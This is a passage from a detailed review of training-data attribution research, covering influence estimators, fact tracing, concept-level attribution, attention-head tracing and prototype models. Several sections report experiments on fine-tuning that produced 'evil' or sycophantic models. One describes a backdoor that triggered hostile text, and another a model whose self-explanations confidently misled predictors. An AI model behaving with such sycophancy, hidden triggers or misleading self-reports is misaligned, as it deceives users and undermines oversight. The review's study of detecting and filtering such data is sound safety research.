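Some of the largest effects are hard to interpret. A model that had lost a rule and was guessing would get half the pairs right, so an accuracy of 6% means it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues accept that, for rules the models had barely learned, removing examples may only shift preferences about the test's sentence templates. The "indirect" evidence also included some direct examples. One sentence contained "those products", an ordinary case of agreement that the filter missed because "products" was not on its list of nouns. For the five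 phenomena that allowed a comparison, removing indirect evidence did more harm than removing direct evidence, but the direct sentences were a random sample and the indirect ones were the top of a ranking.

Even for a model this small, testing the explanation took far more computation than producing it. Training the 275 models to test it took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, while computing the scores took about 190 hours on a slower type of processor.

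### "The data as a whole"

For some behaviours, even a group of 60,000 sentences may be too small to matter. A model trained on any random half of a large English corpus would probably learn to put adjectives before nouns. We might say that such a model learned this word order from the data as a whole.

The best argument against accepting that as an explanation is that it would apply equally well to everything the model does, from adding numbers to refusing a request. It also doesn't help a developer predict which other training sets would produce the behaviour. Dai and colleagues found specific groups of sentences behind rules that seemed to have no particular source, which suggests that one can also give up looking for a source too early.

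The best counterargument is that some effects belong to a collection rather than to any single member. Removing one molecule from a gas makes no measurable difference to its pressure, which physicists explain by the density of the gas and the average energy of its molecules. A complete list of the molecules would be a worse explanation, and a short list of the most influential ones would be misleading. If a model's behaviour depends on a pattern that runs through the whole corpus, ranking documents by influence is misleading in the same way.

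I think the second argument succeeds, but only for an explanation that names the pattern in the data. Physicists can change the density of a gas and predict the new pressure, but no one can make such a prediction from "the data as a whole" without saying which property of the data matters. "The model puts adjectives before nouns because nearly all the text does" is the right kind of explanation. To test it, one would have to rewrite the corpus with the adjectives after the nouns and train a model on the result. Deleting documents at random can't test it, because a random half of the text has the same word order as the whole.

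## What an influential example tells a reader

To find a pattern in the data that an explanation can use, a person usually reads the highest-scoring training examples and guesses what they have in common, but the guess can be wrong even if every score is right.

Suppose a chatbot advises a customer to buy flood insurance, and an attribution method gives a high score to one news story about a flood. Someone who offers the story as an explanation might mean only that the chatbot would have been less likely to give this advice if it hadn't been trained on the story. They might also mean that the story had this effect because of a certain property, such as its account of families who had no insurance. Or they might mean that anyone who reads the story will learn that this property was the reason.

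Each claim needs its own test. Retraining without the story tests the claim that it mattered, which is the only one an accurate influence score supports. Testing the property requires rewriting the story so that the families were insured, changing nothing else, and training again. Testing what readers learn requires asking them to predict the chatbot's advice to other customers.

### The same tiger for a cat and a lion

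*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings et al., 2022) describes an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence function identifies a training photograph of a tiger as influential. A reader might conclude that the classifier recognises the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore. The classifier then wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the influence function identifies the same tiger. This time the reader may take the tiger as a contrast, and wonder what the classifier detected in the tiger but not in the lion.

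Influence scores have signs, so software can avoid some of this confusion by showing whether the tiger pushed the classifier towards its answer or away from it. But the sign does not show which of the tiger's properties was responsible.

A small calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose one classifier uses only membership of the cat family and another uses only stripes. Let the tiger's score for a query be the number of properties that the two images share and the classifier uses:

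| Query | Classifier that uses family | Classifier that uses stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Striped cat | 1 | 1 |
| Plain grey cat | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | 1 | 0 |
| Zebra | 0 | 1 |

The tiger has the same score for the striped cat under both classifiers, so a reader couldn't tell from that score which classifier produced it, however accurate the score was. The tiger's scores for the other animals do differ between the classifiers. This is an advantage of a global explanation, because a whole row of the attribution matrix can contain information about a property that no single cell does. But the row helps only if the queries separate the properties. If every query were a striped cat, the two classifiers would still look the same.

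Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if further observations of the model do not contradict what the reader took from it, whether or not the explanation is correct. This criterion usefully tests the reader's predictions, but it also counts a false belief about stripes as a success until the reader sees how the model handles a lion or a zebra. They recommend telling readers what the model represents, as well as what influenced it, and letting them try further inputs.

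### Splitting a corpus by property

One way to test whether a property of training data matters is to remove all the data that has it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. Then they took the test questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence scores for those questions picked out the sentences with the property.

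The models had the GPT-2 architecture, with about 125 or 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and the tests used pairs of sentences of which only one is acceptable. A model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the results were:

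| Property | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Accuracy, full corpus (%) | Accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 |

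Accuracy on quantifiers stayed high, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. In a manual check, it caught 78% of those it should have removed.

The other properties were facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For these, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia, and tested only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences. For every fact that the full model had learned, they removed all sentences with both names, and sentences with just one of the names unless that name was very common. This lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained without those sentences still got 398 of the full model's 659 learned facts right.

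#### The contrastive score

A sentence about a boy falling off a bicycle may make "The boy hurt himself" more probable, but it may do the same for "The boy hurt herself". Its influence on the correct sentence says little about reflexive pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore subtract one influence from the other:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

Here $z$ is a training sentence, $s^+$ is the acceptable test sentence and $s^-$ is the unacceptable one. If the bicycle sentence has an influence of 0.30 on both test sentences, its contrastive score is zero. A training sentence with an influence of 0.25 on "himself" and 0.05 on "herself" scores 0.20 and ranks above the bicycle sentence. In the tiger example, subtracting the score for the grey cat from the score for the striped cat gives 0 for the classifier that uses family and 1 for the one that uses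 stripes.

The contrast made a large difference for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore". For the other properties, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results.

Outside such tests, somebody has to supply the second sentence, and the choice determines which property the score isolates. Comparing "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself" isolates the pronoun's gender. Comparing it with "The boy hurt him" would isolate the difference between reflexive and ordinary pronouns. An auditor who starts from a chatbot's reply has to decide what the chatbot might have said instead. (Another possibility is to score training data against a concept instead of a test sentence.)

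#### What the scores recovered

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three estimators. GradSim uses plain gradient similarity, while TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, also correct for curvature. They scored samples of about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question had the property. These are the percentages for the contrastive score, again for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

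| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words like "anymore" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Word order after "which" | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but at most 35% of the top ten sentences from the general corpus contained both names, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. That is still far better than chance, since very few sentences mention any particular pair of names. The paper calls GradSim consistently the weakest method, but in its results TrackStar scored well below GradSim on word order after "which".

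BM25, the search formula based on shared words, matched the best estimator on word order after "which" and did worse than the best on everything else except reflexive pronouns. It found sentences with reflexives every time, because "himself" is the only word that separates the two test sentences. This also makes the estimators' successes on reflexives harder to interpret. In 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found, the pronoun was the same as in the question. Someone who reads ten sentences containing "himself" cannot tell whether the model learned that the pronoun must agree with "boy" or only that "himself" is a common word.

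The estimators could also find a property that the model's accuracy did not depend on. They were better at finding sentences with reflexive pronouns when the training set was smaller. But removing these sentences from the smallest set did not lower accuracy, which was 58.1% with them and 61.7% without. A list of influential examples full of reflexive sentences is therefore not evidence that a model needed them.

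Retraining noise may explain some of the weak results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each pair of models from the same starting parameters but shuffled their data separately, and used only one seed. On Wikipedia, only the full model got 261 facts right, and only the model trained without the relevant sentences got 158 others right. If chance changed equally many answers in each direction, 158 of the 261 facts would have little to do with the missing data, and we should not expect influence scores to trace them to it. The counts were 354 and 103 for reflexives, and 69 and 1 for quantifiers, where the scores worked best.

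Some of the reversals have another explanation. Removing sentences about Warsaw can stop the model from preferring Warsaw to Prague as the Czech capital. Sindlinger and colleagues also repeated their analysis with stricter definitions of what a model had learned. In nearly every case, the scores revealed the property more often for questions that had depended on it than for others, although the difference was small for reflexives and for word order after "which". Running several seeds per condition would settle how many of the remaining reversals are due to noise.

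#### Sentences without the property

Many of the top sentences lacked the property but still looked relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", K-FAC might find a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to a boy. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these were among the 22% that were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the fragments rank high because they scaled every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

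They conclude that most of the sentences without the property were indirectly relevant. This is plausible, but they judged relevance by looking for similarities, and with enough kinds of similarity to choose from, almost any sentence can seem relevant. Dai and colleagues' experiment on indirect evidence is more convincing on this point, because they removed the sentences and retrained the model.

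Splitting a corpus also cannot quite prove that the property itself was responsible, because removing a sentence removes all its other properties too. Editing the sentence would test the property more directly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models learned fewer facts when researchers removed or anonymised names in the training text. Anonymising leaves the rest of the sentence in place, so the loss must come from the names.

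### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), who developed TrackStar, report the largest test of fact tracing in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and had it complete 5,415 statements of fact. For each statement, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ten with the highest scores.

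They then checked whether any of the ten sentences stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

| Sentences chosen by | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 50% | 0.90% |
| Known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |

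BM25 was much better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's choices had more than twice the effect. Chang and colleagues found a similar result when they searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 52% of the facts, compared with 85% for BM25, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

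Ruis and co-workers used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis's team found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A reader could go through all 500 and still not find the fact.

The usual defense of these results is that a contributive attribution need not corroborate the answer. Chang and colleagues give examples of how a passage can help without stating the fact. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage is about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California, which suggests that the model used the first name to guess the country. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam.

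Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this reply. Most of the facts that the Wikipedia model had learned survived the removal of every sentence their filter could find with both names. The model must have got those answers some other way, probably by combining weaker clues or favouring common answers.

But the reply is limited because the extra training step measures how sensitive the finished model is to a passage, not how much the passage contributed during training. If the model already predicts a fact well, passages that state it will score low even if the model learned the fact from them. The measure also favors TrackStar, whose scores are built from the same inner products of gradients that approximate the effect of one small training step.

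The reply can also excuse attribution errors. For the model's correct answer that Cadillac began in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage is an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues rightly call this noise. But if an influential passage need not mention the fact, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the passage had a subtle influence or the method made a mistake. Only an experiment such as retraining can settle that, and most people who receive a list of influential passages can't run one.

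Reading the passages can still be useful for investigating errors. Of 1,592 answers that the benchmark marked wrong, 28.5% had a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers turned out to be right as well. For example, the benchmark's answer for Ricky Gervais was "comedian", and the model's was "actor". A reader learns something true from the passage in such cases because it states the reason in words.

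### What model developers ask for

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) is a study of what practitioners would want from attribution. The researchers first interviewed ten people from their own networks who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. Six built models and four used them.

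None of the ten people had heard of training-data attribution. The model users mostly had little interest in training data or no time to look into it, and worried more about when to trust the system. The developers spent much of their time on data, because they usually used a standard architecture and traced most faults to missing entries, wrong labels or outdated records. Nguyen and colleagues therefore focused on developers who want to find the cause of an error.

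They then surveyed 31 people with experience of building models. Each respondent imagined working on an app that identifies birds and another that scores credit applications, and saw one mistake by each model. A mock-up of a debugging tool displayed the training examples most relevant to the mistake. Respondents could define relevance as the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight, and could measure that effect on the loss or on a class probability. They could also choose to display between one and ten examples.

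Most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing one example on the loss, and not one respondent chose that combination. All of them wanted to see at least three examples, and 64% of the choices were for ten. Otherwise their preferences varied:

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Effect of giving the examples more weight | 39% |
| Effect of removing them | 38% |
| Effect of changing their labels | 23% |
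| Measured on the loss | 48% |
| Measured on the probability of the true class | 26% |
| Measured on the probability of the predicted class | 26% |

Unlike the differences in the table, the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. The tool showed at most ten, so respondents might have wanted more.

Respondents' comments explain some of the variety. People came with a theory of what had gone wrong and wanted the tool to test it. Someone who thought the training set had too few pictures of a species wanted to know what adding more would do, rather than what removing one would do. Respondents liked groups of training examples because they give a better overview of an error, provided the group is small enough to read. Some also wanted to group the model's mistakes, since one mistake may be an instance of a wider problem, and to know how a repair would affect the rest of the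 model. These are requests for something closer to a global explanation.

A survey of 31 people about two invented apps is weak evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to the comments than to the percentages. Some respondents tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. The researchers also asked people which information they preferred, but did not test whether they understood why the model went wrong.

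### Whether readers can predict the model

Researchers test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs with and without an explanation. An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps them predict. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and predicts what the model would do if the input were different. For the carnivore classifier, one could show people the cat and the tiger and ask how the classifier would label a zebra.

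No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run either test on training-data attribution. Barshan and colleagues mention earlier work that showed people influential examples alongside a prediction and measured how much they trusted the model, but people can trust a model more without predicting it any better. In their survey of example-based methods, Poché and colleagues judge influential examples more relevant to the model but harder to interpret than examples that merely resemble the query, and they call for user studies.

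Tests of this kind exist for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as predictors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five language models predict how another model's behaviour would change when its input changed. The other model's explanations did not improve these predictions at first. After it was trained to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because its claims were confident and specific but often wrong.

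An influential example might mislead people in the same way. Someone who sees the tiger may conclude that the classifier relies on stripes. If it relies on membership in the cat family instead, they will mispredict its output for lions and zebras, which they might have predicted correctly without an explanation.

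## Attributing to concepts and internal features

In the tiger example, no single score could show whether the classifier had used stripes or membership of the cat family. If a developer can find a signal for stripes inside the classifier, they can treat its strength as the behaviour to explain and trace it to the training data. This produces a list of images that made the classifier respond more strongly to stripes, so the reader knows which property the list is about.

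### Concept Influence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that texts expressing the concept lie further along it.

One way to find such a direction is to fit a linear probe to labelled examples, so that texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. An autoencoder needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

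Let $\mathbf{a}(x;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer for a text $x$, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the concept's direction. Concept Influence is an influence function whose behaviour is the concept's strength, $\phi(\theta) = \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(x;\theta)$, instead of the loss on a test example. Up to the factor $1/n$, a training example $z$ therefore has the usual influence score, $-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the concept in the model's activations on $x$. (The paper leaves out this minus sign and another one later in the derivation, and the two omissions cancel.)

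The method still needs a text $x$. For this, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that expressed the concept most strongly, averaging over up to five.

### From influence to a simple probe score

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, but a series of simplifications makes its scores much faster to compute. The first ignores curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-\nabla\phi^\top\nabla\ell(z)$.

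The chain rule then splits each gradient in two. Let $J_x$ describe how the activations on $x$ change with the parameters, and let $\mathbf{g}_z$ describe how the loss on $z$ changes with the activations on $z$. Parameters above the chosen layer can't affect the concept's strength, so they drop out, and the score becomes

$$-\mathbf{v}^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \mathbf{g}_z$$

The matrix $J_xJ_z^\top$ describes how far a training step on $z$ carries over to the activations on $x$. Replacing it with the identity as well leaves $-\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{g}_z$, which no longer depends on $x$.

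The vector $-\mathbf{g}_z$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move for the model to fit $z$ better. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by comparing the training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model itself gives to the same prompt $p$:

$$\mathbf{v}^\top\big[\mathbf{a}(p,y) - \mathbf{a}(p,y')\big]$$

This is Projection Difference, a score from Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer and uses only $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{a}(p,y)$, the probe's output on the training example.

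Suppose a training answer has a reading of 3 for some trait, and the model's own answer to the same prompt also has a reading of 3. A second training answer has a reading of 2, but the model's own answer to that prompt has a reading of 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher, even though the model already answers that way and has little to learn from it. Projection Difference subtracts the model's reading from the training answer's, giving 0 and 2, so it more sensibly ranks the second training answer higher.

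Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is generous, because the derivation doesn't bound the error from replacing two matrices with the identity. Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity in effect assumes that every training example carries over equally well to every query, which is least plausible when the training data and the queries are about different things.

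The gain in speed is large. These are the times for scoring 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

The times for the two slower methods don't include estimating the inverse Hessian.

### Filtering out the data behind a bad trait

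Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. To test a ranking, they retrained either without the highest-ranked training examples or on only those examples.

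For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The fast scores did well on opinions and medical advice, but on the maths problems Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, presumably because wrong answers don't sound evil, even if training on many of them has a bad effect. The ranking of the methods also varied, with Projection Difference the best at finding the data behind Qwen's sycophancy on two of the datasets. Training on insecure code did not misalign Llama at all.

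Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked as most influential sometimes made a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was roughly 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with the selected subset, according to Kowal and colleagues' summary of the work for FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of them are based.

This shows that the rankings can find a small part of the dataset that produces more of the trait than the whole does, but not how much of the increase came from the ranking. Half of the full dataset was secure code, which probably diluted the effect, so merely separating insecure code from secure code might also have raised the score. Training on the same number of randomly chosen insecure examples would test this, but the paper describes no such run. Kowal and colleagues do observe that some misaligned examples are worse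 than others, which suggests that the ranking contributed something.

The comparison also doesn't explain the original 1%. It measures the effect of the selected examples by themselves, whereas an attribution is supposed to estimate their effect as part of the full dataset. Removing them from the full dataset and retraining would test that directly, but a score of 1% has little room to fall.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by which features of a sparse autoencoder they activated. One query was a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions scored groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence scored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. The autoencoder came from a Gemma model, so the groups reflect how Gemma represents the texts, which may differ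 from how Qwen does.

Removing whole groups is also imprecise. The top 20% of groups by Concept Influence contained 70% of the training examples, but only half of the dataset was misaligned, so at least two in seven of the examples in those groups were harmless.

Vector Filter, the simplest score, did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the experiment is better evidence about choosing data efficiently than about tracing a serious fault.

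### Tracing a component of the model

The target can also be a part of the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, to training data. It focuses mainly on induction heads, which make "B" more likely after an "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text.

To measure an induction head, Chen and colleagues give the model sequences of random tokens that repeat, and add up how much the head's own output raises the score of each correct next token. This sum is the behaviour $\phi$. They also restrict the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own parameters, $\theta_h$:

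$$-\nabla_{\theta_h}\phi^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z)$$

The restriction saves computation and excludes effects on the rest of the model, but it also misses indirect effects. For example, an induction head may rely on a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. A training example that helped the induction head only by strengthening the previous-token head would get no credit.

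Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form, using the original seeds and data order. Cancelling the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, which were at most about 10% of the samples in that period, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating these samples made the heads form sooner, and doing either to random samples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

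Induction heads ended up about equally strong whether the high-scoring samples were deleted or duplicated. In another test, the heads continued to develop while 95% of the samples in a stretch of training had no effect on the parameters. Chen and colleagues conclude that the formation of these heads is a collective property of the training data, and that the high-scoring samples mostly change how fast it happens. An explanation that listed only those samples would account for how fast the heads form but not why they form.

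The high-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included XML, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings in which the same four letters recur. To test the effect of these patterns, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe those in the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text strengthened the induction heads in all four models by 10% to 16% compared with ordinary training. Using patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples strengthened its induction heads by only 2.6%.

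These tests explain more than a list of influential documents does, because they identify a property of the data and show the effect of adding more of it. The comparison with ordinary training doesn't show whether other kinds of repetitive text would have worked as well.

Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so the finding applies to the mechanism more than to any one head. This matters because in the largest of the four models, some induction heads stopped acting as induction heads partway through training, and others seemed to take over. An explanation tied to one of the heads that stopped would no longer have been true.

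The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads underlie the ability. But the experiment changed the training data, and repetitive data could have strengthened the heads and improved the ability separately. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden common causes are possible.

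They also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the top samples, since retraining at that size takes too much computation.

### The part of a training image that mattered

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, refine the training side of the attribution from whole images to pixels. They compute the cosine similarity $S$ between the loss gradients on a training image and a test image, then take the derivative of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image. These derivatives form a map of the image, with large values at pixels where a slight change would change $S$ a lot.

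The map depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

Bacha and George also planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then training a classifier to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the classifier often mistook the sheep in them for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights the important parts of a test image, highlighted the sheep. It could not have revealed the problem, because the square was absent. The most influential training images contained the square, and the maps highlighted it. In the similar experiment with marked x-rays, a reader had to notice the mark without such maps.

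To check the maps more generally, Bacha and George masked parts of training images and trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier further. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the others with the dataset's average value, and took one training step on the result. The table shows the average change in the loss on the test image, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Share of pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
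|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. Bacha and George call this retraining, but it was a single extra step, and the masked images came from held-out data. The test therefore shows which pixels the finished model would respond to. To test which pixels it had learned from, one would instead have to mask the region throughout the training set and retrain from scratch.

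A pixel map also leaves some interpretation to the reader, because it can highlight a red square without showing whether the square's colour, shape or position mattered.

### Building the trace into the model

Instead of explaining an ordinary model after training, a developer could train one that is easier to trace. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, present a design of this kind called PRISM. It works like other language models until the last step, where an ordinary model multiplies its final activations $\mathbf{z}$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. PRISM compares $\mathbf{z}$ with thousands of learned vectors called prototypes, keeps the few most similar, and writes $\mathbf{z}$ as a weighted sum of these plus a remainder $\mathbf{r}$. The token scores then split in the same way:

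$$W\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{r} + \sum_i a_i\, W\mathbf{p}_i$$

The weight $a_i$ is the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{z}$ and the prototype $\mathbf{p}_i$, and is never negative. Each prototype therefore contributes a fixed pattern of token scores, scaled by how well it matches the current text.

In one of Ley and colleagues' examples, a small model trained on children's stories has to supply the word after "a little" in a sentence about how a broken thing can be fixed. A prototype for set phrases provides most of the support for "bit", while prototypes for practical help and social support favour "help".

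During training, two extra terms in the loss pull each prototype towards the activations of some real text, and each piece of text towards its nearest prototype. In the children's-story model, these terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and the nearest real text from 0.18 to 0.99, and the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Adding prototypes to an already trained model gave a similarity of at most 0.47, so the design is not much help in explaining an existing model.

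PRISM's effect on performance depends on the training data. With 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, PRISM matched an ordinary model on one web corpus, averaging 49.0% on seven tests compared with the ordinary model's 48.9%. On another corpus, it scored 47.3% compared with 49.7%, and needed 50 billion tokens to catch up.

Ley and colleagues trace a prediction to the training data by restricting the influence function to the prototypes. Each position in the training text uses only a few prototypes, so the software can store a short record of each position in advance. On a 124-million-parameter model, scoring was about 470 times as fast as EK-FAC with these stored records, but only twice as fast without them.

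In that comparison, they judged the rankings by how much they overlapped with those from EK-FAC and from slower versions of their own method. They don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth, and since EK-FAC can be wrong about the effects of retraining, the overlap is weak evidence that PRISM's rankings are right.

The split into prototypes is exact but covers only the last step of the computation. The layers that produce $\mathbf{z}$ are as hard to trace as those of any other language model, and the influence calculation holds them fixed. The training texts nearest to a prototype show what it responds to, but the model may have learned that response from other texts.

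### A wrong concept and a missing one

An attribution to a concept can be accurate and still mislead, because it inherits any error in the probe. Suppose cruelty corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in a model's activations, but the cruel people in the probe's training examples were also angry, so the probe points along (0.8, 0.6). Training on a calm but cruel text shifts the activations by (2, 0), and training on an angry but harmless one shifts them by (0, 3). Only the first text makes the model crueller, but its score on the probe is 1.6, lower than the harmless text's 1.8.

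Retraining would not expose this mistake if the same probe were used to measure the result, because the angry text does raise the probe's reading more. Features and prototypes can mislead similarly if their labels are wrong. A language model wrote PRISM's labels from each prototype's top tokens and nearest texts, and Ley and colleagues offer the labels only as rough summaries.

The remedy is to measure the outcome without using the probe. Kowal and colleagues rated their retrained models by what the models wrote, so a probe that detected only anger would probably have done badly. The rater can be wrong too, and if the probe and the rater are both based on the same description of evil, they may share its faults. Still, this part of the objection can be tested, and the probes mostly passed in Kowal and colleagues' experiments.

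The objection that someone must choose the concept beforehand is harder to answer, because a model may have learned something nobody has thought of. In ordinary attribution, someone also has to choose the test items. But a developer can use a strange reply as a query before understanding what is wrong with it, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone can already name.

Kowal and colleagues respond with an experiment that finds features by comparing models. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to write hostile text whenever the prompt contained a trigger. They trained crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected the features that had changed most. When they traced these features to the training data, examples with the trigger ranked well above the others. The area under the precision-recall curve,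 a measure of ranking quality, was 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

Selecting the features required no knowledge of the trigger, which is evidence that one can trace a behaviour without naming it first. However, it required the model from before the fine-tuning and clean data for comparison, so the approach can find what one stage of training added, but not an unknown behaviour that was there from the start. The model was also tiny, and half of the examples contained the trigger, far more than an auditor could expect in practice.

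Another approach is to learn the directions from all the data, as PRISM and Rosser's Gradient Atoms do. This avoids naming concepts in advance, but someone still has to interpret the results, and the largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes. PRISM does measure how much its prototypes leave out. In the children's-story model, removing that remainder raised the prediction loss by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08.

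Concept Influence has no such remainder, so a developer who traces ten concepts can't tell from them whether an eleventh matters more. The developer could partly make up for this by also running ordinary attribution on a broad set of replies and looking for highly ranked training examples that score low on all ten concepts.

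## Criteria for a global method and how to test them

Tracing ten concepts or clustering a thousand mistakes gives a partial account of a model, and a developer needs a way to judge whether that account is good enough. There appears to be no agreed list of criteria for this. The seven below are a synthesis of separate papers, most of which argued for one or two of them in the context of explaining single outputs.

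### Seven conditions

Suppose a developer claims that posts from health forums, which make up 2% of the training text, cause a chatbot to give drug doses without a warning. A global explanation would consist of many such claims.

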